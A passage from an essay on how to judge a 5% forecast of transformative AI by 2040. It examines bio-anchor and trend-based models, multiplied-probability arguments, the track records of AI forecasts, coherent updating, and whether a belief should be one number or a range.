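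Cotra's readers checked whether her new numbers were consistent. If transformative AI hasn't already arrived, the numbers imply about a 6.3% chance per year that it arrives from 2036 to 2040, but only 2.2% per year in the following decade. Cotra defended the drop by arguing that spending on AI was growing very quickly and, if it didn't lead to transformative AI, would eventually become too large to keep growing at that rate. One reader agreed, but said that a drop this sharp requires confidence that spending will slow at almost exactly 2040, and that anyone less sure of the date should spread the slowdown over many years.

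Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he wrote, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computing power sounds more reasonable only because people know less about how either would use it.

He argued that dating AGI from computing power requires two graphs, one showing how much people know about building minds in each year and the other showing how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and that the brain provides neither. He also argued that calculations based on today's best methods will tend to overestimate the computing power later researchers will need, because knowledge accumulates. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, which answers part of this criticism, but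 she chose the rate of improvement by judgement.

Finally, he noted that her median was about 30 years away, which is where an old joke says AI forecasts always put AGI. He imagined her employer replying that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 even if somebody had used it years earlier, which would make the 30-year gap a coincidence.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Cotra credits with helping to change her views, replied in the comments that computing power deserves "pride of place" in a forecast. Progress depends on computing power, human research and time, he argued, and computing power has grown by far the most. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, questioned whether this growth made computing power the main cause of progress. She doubted that an old chatbot could compete with GPT-3, however much computing power it had.

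A comparison of chess programs gives some support to both. Paul Christiano reported that someone with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship for about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. With modern hardware and the old software, they could have done it for less than a thousandth. But software matters much more for matching the best programs of 2015, because the old programs gain little from extra computing power.

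Shulman's reply gives a good reason to include computing power in a forecast, but it doesn't show that we can work out from the brain how much is enough. A forecaster can be right about what drives progress and still misjudge how much more is needed. In a later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander found that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions had held up well, including her expectation that larger models would keep improving, but he thought her original date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

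### Ten steps to less than 1%

The lowest of these estimates comes from breaking the problem into steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They took the contest's definition to require AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

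| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
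| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Eight of the ten probabilities are 46% or higher, yet the product of all ten is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. The typical probability (the geometric mean) is 58%. Raising it to 74% would make the result 5%, and raising it to 79% would make it 10%. Modest disagreements about each step also compound. Doubling the odds of every condition would raise 60% to 75% and 90% to 95%. Few people could confidently call those changes wrong, but together they would make the result about eight times higher, at 3.3%.

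A common objection is that the steps are not independent. Success in one makes success in the others more likely, because the same fast progress helps with all of them. For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that research goes well, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 48% chance overall.

| Number of steps | Multiplying 48% for each step | Correct chance that all succeed |
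|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 30% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 14% |

Simple multiplication fails badly here because it uses the wrong probabilities. Success in the first step is evidence that research is going well, so the probability of the second step rises to 73%, and if that also succeeds, the probability of the third rises to 85%. Multiplying 48%, 73% and 85% gives the correct 30%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they used conditional probabilities of this kind. They gave cheap chips and rapid factory construction better odds than they would have without AGI on the way. They also raised the risks of war and regulation, because governments may react badly to machines that threaten jobs and military power. The simple objection about independence therefore does not apply. It is harder to say whether they adjusted far enough, because it is difficult to imagine a world that already has cheap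 AI as capable as a person and then judge how well its robots work without relying on present conditions.

The choice of steps matters more. A step is necessary only if every route requires it, and several of these are not necessary for transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it. AI that did the work of scientists might transform the world without good robots, costs low enough for ordinary jobs, an enormous expansion of the chip industry or the ability to learn faster than people. If those four conditions are removed, the remaining probabilities multiply to 23%. That estimate is too high, because even a small population of AI scientists would need affordable computing power. But changing the definition can raise the result more than fiftyfold without altering any of the remaining probabilities.

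The least likely condition, that AGI costs under $25 an hour to run, also depends on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that AGI would probably need within a factor of 10,000 of that. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose forecast Yudkowsky criticises, had put the brain at about 10¹³. These estimates differ by a factor of at least ten million, and the cost of running AGI depends directly on which is closer.

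### Extrapolating what AI can do

Trend models start from the abilities of existing AI systems, so they avoid having to compare machines with brains. Most use METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the time it takes to grow from *H*₀ to a target *H* is

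*D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀).

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, assuming that the length of tasks it can complete doubles every 170 days. If a month is 167 working hours, this implies between eight and nine doublings from a starting length of about 26 minutes. Redwood Research chose month-long tasks because AI that can complete them might begin to speed up AI research substantially. But it had little confidence in a four-year extrapolation, since growth in computing power might slow towards the end of that period and task lengths might start growing faster than exponentially.

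The table varies both the target and the speed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, at 50% reliability. In the first and last rows, the first doubling takes 170 days, and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time, respectively, than the one before.

| Doubling time | Years to one-month tasks | Years to one-year tasks | Years to ten-year tasks |
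|---|---|---|---|
| 170 days, then shrinking | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 89 days | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 170 days | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 196 days | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| 170 days, then growing | 5.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |

The end of 2040 is 15.4 years after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Only one of the 15 combinations takes longer than that. The doubling time would have to average about 460 days, well over twice the long-run figure, for year-long tasks to remain out of reach until then. So a person who gives 5% by 2040 must think it very likely that either the trend will slow sharply or AI could complete tasks of this length without transforming the world.

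The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate version. The first milestone it forecasts is an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In outline, its original model sets the horizon such a system would need, estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that horizon requires, and forecasts when a company will have it. This is much like Cotra's approach, except that the estimate of required compute is based on METR's tasks instead of the brain.

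Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, so forecasters have to choose one. They also have to choose the shape of the trend. In the shrinking row of the table, doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 4.7 years. An infinite horizon could make sense, because an AI system that can recover from its own mistakes might be able to continue a task for as long as necessary. Lifland discusses when this might happen in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode on *AI 2027*. If a forecaster assumes such a curve, the choice of target hardly matters, because ten-year tasks become feasible only about four months after one-year tasks. The data don't establish which shape is right. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is far short of a month.

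In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer to the forecast behind *AI 2027*, acknowledging that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". One of the group's forecasters has described how the model influenced his dates without determining them. In early 2025 two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or might leave something out. When the group later corrected errors in the model, he moved his date for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

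The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported better modelling and evidence but only slightly earlier dates, which made the group somewhat more confident in its forecasts.

A deliberate slowdown could make a large difference to a forecast for 2040. One of Cotra's readers pointed out that if regulation ends up delaying AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no slowdown will have left out the most important factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 37% chance that regulation or a delay caused by AI itself would prevent transformative AGI by 2043. Applying their figure to a 90% forecast that assumes no slowdown lowers it to 57%, or somewhat higher if some of the delays are short.

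Other critics doubt that the horizons measure the right thing. The forum contributor who put AGI by 2034 below 0.02% argued that success on METR's tasks may never carry over to real work, and asked how good at Go a program would have to be before anyone expected it to bake a croissant. METR's tasks have clear, checkable results, which much real work lacks. The *AI 2027* forecasters wrote that generalising from hard, checkable tasks to vaguer ones intuitively doesn't seem very difficult. The contributor replied that it might take 20 years of research.

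Kokotajlo has given a 30% to 40% chance that current methods will stall within a few years. He thought heavily funded researchers would then probably find better ones, perhaps between 2030 and 2035. The contributor asked why the breakthrough should come then and not in the 2070s. Trends in time horizons can't settle this, because the timing depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

Another participant in the same discussion replied that a very low estimate involves just as much judgement. If nobody can forecast when research will succeed, nobody can be sure it won't succeed soon. This is a strong argument against an estimate of 0.02% but a weaker one against 5%, which leaves more room for error.

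### Adding evidence to a base rate

Davidson intended his figure as a prior, a starting probability for people to revise using the evidence he had left out. Much of that evidence concerns how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which the trend models are meant to capture. The size of the revision depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. The table shows the ratio needed to reach a given probability, treating AGI and transformative AI as the same event.

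| Starting point | Ratio needed to end at 5% | Ratio needed to end at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (*f* = 1/1000) | 4.0 | 41 |
| 3.7% (*f* = 1/300) | 1.4 | 14 |
| 7.7% (*f* = 1/100) | 0.6 | 6.5 |

A person who accepts Davidson's best guess for *f* but still says 5% is treating everything known about AI progress as weak evidence, only 1.4 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. With *f* at 1/100, they would have to think the evidence counts against AGI by 2040. With *f* at 1/1000, they can give recent progress more weight, but they must explain why anyone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take a thousand years. Starting from Davidson's best guess, the panel experts' 35% for AI with an impact on the scale of agriculture requires a ratio of 14. Most of the disagreement between 5% and 35% could therefore be about how strong the evidence from recent progress is, even if both sides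 agree on the base rate.

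## How earlier small probabilities about AI turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI by 2040 yet, but forecasters have also given small probabilities to narrower events in AI, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. Several times since 2021, AI systems have passed a hard test sooner than skilled forecasters thought likely. People predicting human-level AI, however, have more often expected it too soon.

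### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to four AI results, all of which occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
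| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One event happening after a forecaster gave it a 2.3% chance is weak evidence against the forecaster. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. The stronger evidence is that all four errors were in the same direction. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But a better language model tends to do better on all of these tests, so the results are not independent. In the extreme case, where the Olympiad result could not happen without the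 other three, the chance of all four is 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. The evidence therefore favours the experts by 65 to 1 if the results are independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they are completely linked.

Many other events that participants thought unlikely did not happen. Partly for this reason, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. They also failed to beat one that extends the current trend. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate.

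Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So the AI results don't justify raising every small probability, or trusting specialists whenever they expect their field to advance quickly.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers on Karnofsky's 10% estimate, had already seen forecasters underestimate AI. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. Most of the rise came from one language model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

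Steinhardt (2023) recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that the tournament's superforecasters also failed to account for Minerva. In their initial forecasts, made around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, but it had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time, so their advantage may not reflect better judgement.

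Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were quite good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He also noticed that experts did better when they made formal forecasts for small rewards than they had in hallway conversations the year before, though those who registered forecasts may simply have been better informed. A casual "5% by 2040" is probably more like the hallway predictions than the formal forecasts.

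### Forecasts made since

In late 2025, the institute asked its standing panel to predict AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test introduced by Olympiad medallists. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper introducing the test, reported that the best model solved none of those problems without external tools. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

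After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, already reaching the median forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The reader therefore thought that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump in the top score suggested. This is a reasonable caution about how large the error was, but the forecast for 2026 was still too low.

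The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR added a model that could manage 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Not every group has underestimated AI. The research organisation Epoch AI helped analyse 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Most found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

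| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars by the end of 2025, but it was 30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

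People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's AI test scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. A good record on such predictions is therefore little help in deciding whose date to believe.

### Dates that passed

In Müller and Bostrom's poll from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022. The medians for the four groups ranged from 2020 to 2024. All those dates have passed, and few people would say that AI could carry out most human professions by any of them. But this is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast, because a forecaster who had said 1% would have given non-arrival a 99% chance rather than 90%, which is only 1.1 times as high. Having 170 respondents does not make the evidence stronger, because they were all forecasting the same event.

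Müller and Bostrom remark in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. Others put the gap at 30 years. Müller and Bostrom's own respondents fit the pattern, with a median date for an even chance of 2040, then about 28 years away.

Always predicting that AI is the same number of years away could be coherent, though it looks foolish, because the median date never gets closer if the chance of success is the same every year. A median wait of 30 years implies a yearly chance of 2.3%, which would leave a 20% chance of no success in the 70 years since 1956. The habit is harder to defend for someone who thinks research is cumulative, because the wait should then get shorter. In the surveys of AI researchers, the median wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

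When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972 about human-level computing, roughly one in six expected it in about 20 years, which proved far too early, and a quarter thought it would take more than 50 years.

Old predictions can also be hard to grade. For example, readers of Yudkowsky's essay on AGI timelines disagreed about what Hans Moravec had predicted. In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted that a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and that a personal computer would do so by about 2030. One reader thought he also expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. A critic could therefore judge Moravec wrong in 2010, when a defender could still say that his prediction ran until 2038.

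More recent predictions have been easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 that a particular project would reach AGI by the end of the year. Neither happened. Well-calibrated 60% forecasts still fail two times in five, so these cases show only that people make mistakes in both directions.

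The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario offers a better test, because it contains many measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the group published in early 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group later revised that figure to about 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone predicted for the end of 2027 would slip to mid-2029. At 75%, it would slip to late 2028. The scenario was too fast, but a delay of a year or two would not show that 5% by 2040 was a good estimate.

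Some of the shortfall came from a poor estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project had guessed how much AI was speeding up programmers before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project later decided that its figure for early 2025 had been too high, which made subsequent progress look slower. One of the forecasters also wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

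### From test scores to transformation

An AI system can pass a test earlier than forecast without bringing a transformation much closer. ForecastBench, for example, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to beat ForecastBench's superforecaster benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

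This looks like another case of AI moving faster than people expected, although it has matched the superforecasters rather than beaten them. But many of those who had predicted an early date also thought it would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) explains that the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions from the ones AI systems now answer. Access to data helps on many of the questions, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually get a good score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in making these objections, but the institute makes some of them too.

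A person could therefore expect AI to pass every test on schedule and still give transformative AI a 5% chance by 2040. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. Much of their disagreement is about what test scores mean, so higher scores alone won't settle it. Revenue is a more direct measure of how much AI is used, and forecasters underestimated it by half, but 30 billion dollars is still tiny compared with the world economy.

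Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. One question from the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Here too, only a "yes" would provide much evidence about which group was right.

A forecast close to 5% can be checked even sooner. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what would happen along the way. Someone who says "5% by 2040" could follow this advice by writing down what they expect AI to do by 2028 and 2030.

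### How a coherent forecast moves

While the outcome is unknown, people can still examine how a forecast changes. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If some piece of news has a probability *q*, then

*p* = *q* × *p*(with the news) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(without it).

Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 5%, and they see a 10% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise it to 20%. Without the breakthrough, the estimate must fall to 3.3%, because 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 5%. The forecaster will probably revise downwards next year, but an upward revision would be much larger, so the expected change is zero. If they expected to end up higher on average, they should already have raised their estimate.

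The rule also limits how often large changes should happen. A coherent forecaster who starts at *p* has at most a *p*/*x* chance of ever reaching *x*, since otherwise the average would exceed *p*. Someone at 5% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%, and at most a one-in-seven chance of reaching the panel experts' 35%.

Too much movement is also a bad sign. If a coherent forecaster squares each revision and adds up the squares until the outcome is known, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the initial forecast. For a forecast of 5%, that is 0.0475. Each move between 5% and 15% adds 0.01, so five such moves exceed the expected total. Someone who keeps moving like this is probably reacting to mood or to the wording of the question. Greenblatt's shifts from about 25% to 15% and then to 29% add up to only 0.03, against an expected total of 0.19 for someone starting at 25%,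 so they don't suggest overreaction.

### When the gut catches up

People can break the averaging rule without noticing, because their gut feelings can be weaker than their beliefs. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith describes having accepted the arguments about dangerous AI for years without being viscerally worried. Many people he met were also convinced intellectually but still expected, at a gut level, that life would carry on as normal. When impressive AI appears, people like this may become much more worried, even if they had said all along that it was coming.

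Carlsmith regards this as a mistake. People who think a development is likely, and expect it to alarm them, should be more worried now. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2040. They also give an 80% chance that AI will complete month-long projects on its own by 2030, and expect to raise their 5% to 15% if it does. Even if their estimate would otherwise drop to zero, it should now be at least 0.8 × 15%, or 12%. To be consistent, they must raise the 5%, lower the 80%, or decide that seeing AI complete month-long projects would raise their estimate less than they now expect.

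People can learn from events they expected, provided they weren't certain of them. In this example, seeing AI complete the projects should raise a coherent forecaster's probability from 12% to 15%. If it rises from 5% to 15% instead, the forecaster had probably been ignoring information they already had.

A gut feeling can be right when the arguments are wrong, because it can reflect things a person hasn't put into words. Carlsmith once took his own calm as possible evidence against the arguments for this reason. A dramatic demonstration can also change a gut feeling more than it should. Some predictable changes are towards less worry. Carlsmith thinks that public sympathy for concern about AI surprised some pessimists and should have made them a little more hopeful.

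Changing a gut feeling can also be unpleasant. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a personal account of the costs and benefits of coming to feel beliefs about AI that the writer had held only intellectually. A forecaster only needs to correct the number, not the feeling.

### What revisions reveal

Metaculus's median date for AGI moved much earlier between 2023 and 2025, then slightly later. The table converts the dates into rough chances of AGI by the end of 2040, assuming a constant yearly chance.

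| Date of forecast | Median date | Wait | Implied chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2039 | 16 years | 53% |
| 2025 | 2031 | 6 years | 83% |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years | 80% |

The later date in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more sceptical, because the wait remained about six years. The earlier change reflects a real shift in opinion, because the wait fell by ten years over about two years. Even that shift isn't evidence of incoherence, because a coherent forecaster who starts at 53% can have up to a 64% chance of reaching 83% at some point.

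These figures don't show whether the median moved because forecasters changed their minds or because new ones with earlier dates joined. The institute avoids this problem by surveying the same panel again. Over nine months, 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level on Nate Silver's scale, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. They had all lived through the same AI news, so if the news had driven these changes, most should have gone the same way. Either people drew opposite conclusions from it, or many of their answers were never very stable.

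A long run of changes in one direction is more suspicious. In each survey after 2016, AI researchers gave an earlier date for machines that can do every task, most recently 2042. Sarma and colleagues find that the dates from surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and take this agreement as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods differ, but the people using them follow the same news and often read each other's work.

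The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the researchers met a series of genuine surprises or reacted too slowly to each one. But anyone who expects the next survey to give a date earlier than 2042 has no reason to wait for it before adopting an earlier date.

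## Whether a rough belief should be one number or a range

Dana, the imaginary forecaster, settled on a 6% chance of transformative AI by 2040 but thought anything from 3% to 12% was defensible. Philosophers disagree about what someone in her position should believe. On the precise view, she should have a single credence, such as 6%, and the range only describes how shaky it is. On the imprecise view, her credence should be the whole range, because her evidence doesn't support 6% over 3% or 12%. Two people with the same evidence can make different decisions because they disagree about this.

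### One number and its resilience

A credence is resilient if its holder expects it to move little with further evidence or thought, and two equal credences can differ widely in resilience. Someone might give a 50% chance that a fair coin about to be tossed will land heads, and a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of. The credence about the coin is far more resilient, because an hour of research would hardly change it, while a few seconds online would settle the question about the town.

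In an essay on an effective altruism forum, one defender of precision recommends giving an unrounded best estimate along with its resilience, which is how little it would be likely to change with more work. Dana might say "6%, but another five hours of work would probably move me by about three points". She could also give a range for what she thinks a group of superforecasters would say. Karnofsky did something similar when he said how confident he was that a thorough inquiry would result in a probability above 10%, and above 1%.

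Resilience matters most when people can investigate before they decide. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $12 million if transformative AI arrives by 2040. For someone who puts the probability at exactly 5%, the expected loss without the precaution is 0.05 × $12 million = $0.6 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so it isn't worth buying. It becomes worth buying when the probability is above 1/12, or about 8.3%.

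Suppose a study would move this person to either 1% or 20%. For the average to stay at 5%, the chance of ending at 20% must be 21%. At 20%, they would pay 1 for the precaution instead of facing an expected loss of 2.4, saving 1.4. The study is therefore worth up to 21% of 1.4, or about 0.29. A study that could only move them to 4% or 6% would be worth nothing, because they would refuse the precaution either way. But on the precise view, if they have to decide today, resilience makes no difference and they should act on the 5%.

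A commenter on the essay objected that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert. Stating the estimate's resilience helps, but people may repeat the number without it. The essayist also argued that even mediocre forecasters' finer distinctions probably contain some information, although the rounding experiments found clear losses mainly among superforecasters. He reasoned that small differences can tend in the right direction even when nobody can draw them reliably. That is plausible for questions like those in the experiments, which forecasters answer often and get feedback on. The other side doubts that anyone's intuitions about 2040 are accurate enough for such small differences to be informative.

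### The case for a range

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against ranges, but it gives a good example of evidence that makes them attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and 18%, 54% and 91% seem equally hard to justify as the probability that the next object is toothpaste. More computing power or a better brain wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't determine a number.

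The philosopher James M. Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". In a 2010 paper he argued for representing a belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set works like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion, and it includes every opinion the evidence doesn't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that each member updates separately on new evidence.

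Someone's credence in transformative AI by 2040 might be the range from 1% to 20%. If they learn something twice as likely in a world where it is coming as in one where it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 2), the range becomes 2% to 33%, but they may be no closer to deciding whether to buy the precaution. Someone at exactly 5% would start buying it after evidence with a ratio of just over 1.7. For every number in the range from 1% to 20% to favour buying, the ratio would have to reach 9.

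Defenders of ranges think that if you have no idea how the large considerations balance, a small extra one shouldn't settle the matter. But this means that someone with a wide range can gather modest evidence for years without ever reaching a verdict. A range that starts at 0% is worse, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the bottom of the range will never move. People who use ranges therefore need reasons for leaving numbers out, and can't include every number just to be safe.

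### An argument with the *AI 2027* forecasters

A discussion of *AI 2027* tested both views on real forecasts. One critic had suggested a new subtitle saying, in effect, that the scenario used mathematics to combine arbitrary intuitions. One of the forecasters found this fairly reasonable except for "arbitrary", since he and his colleagues had thought about the subject longer than almost anyone and had something of a track record. He argued that forecasting AGI is important and that no forecast can cover all the important factors without some intuitive estimates, so people should make such forecasts and publish them.

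Another participant objected to the last step because he saw no reason to trust intuition to produce a precise figure. The arrival of AGI has no close precedent, forecasters get little feedback on it, and informed people still disagree about it. His objection applies even to wide forecasts. A forecaster can spread AGI's arrival over a century and still claim too much precision by putting the median in exactly 2034.

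A third person replied that this was an argument against having probabilities for any unprecedented event, and that forecasters had done reasonably well with increasingly unprecedented ones. The objector said he still wanted probabilities, but vaguer ones for stranger events. He thought success in other fields showed only that people could be precise up to a point in those fields. The third person answered that a range of probabilities is not a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number, and that the objector was still unwilling to state a median.

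The forecaster then asked what the objector would prefer people to do. The objector described someone choosing a median for part of a model and wavering between 40 and 50. He said that if they can't name a reason for preferring either, or can name reasons on both sides but can't weigh them, they should keep the whole range from 40 to 50. They don't have to keep every number that occurs to them. For example, he thought his own sense of the pace of AI was good enough to reject 2060 as a median date for AGI in favour of 2030, because it drew on a lot of reading.

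The forecaster agreed that nobody could pin these inputs down precisely, but didn't think this made the work less valuable. He said the model gave people a framework for thinking about timelines and showed the reasoning behind his group's views. This answer puzzled the objector. If the inputs were imprecise, he said, publishing precise results could mislead people, and a forecast in ranges would be more transparent.

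The complaint about the published results is fair, though a forecaster who uses single numbers could answer much of it by publishing the output for several defensible inputs. Both sides can use the test of naming a reason, but it doesn't produce exact limits, because someone who can't choose between 40 and 50 may also be unable to say whether 52 belongs in the range. Defenders of ranges admit that the end points are partly arbitrary, but reply that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making more. The wording of a question can also shift the end points, as it can shift a single estimate, so the influences that might have distorted Dana's 6% might also have distorted her 3% and 12%.

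### Five ways to decide about a precaution

A person with a single credence chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. A person with a range needs another rule, because different options can be best at different numbers in the range. Elga discusses two well-known rules. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's rule is to find each option's worst expected result across the range, then choose the option for which that result is least bad. Isaac Levi's rule, leaving aside some further conditions, permits any option that is best for at least one number in the range.

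The table applies these rules to the precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 12.

| Credence in AI by 2040 | How the person decides | Expected loss without the precaution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | Lowest expected loss | 0.6 | Don't buy |
| 1% to 20%, spread evenly (mean 10.5%) | Lowest expected loss | 1.26 | Buy |
| 1% to 20%, with equal weight on each doubling (mean 6.3%) | Lowest expected loss | 0.76 | Don't buy |
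| 1% to 20%, no weights | Least bad worst expected result | 2.4 at worst | Buy |
| 1% to 20%, no weights | Anything best somewhere in the range | 0.12 to 2.4 | Either |

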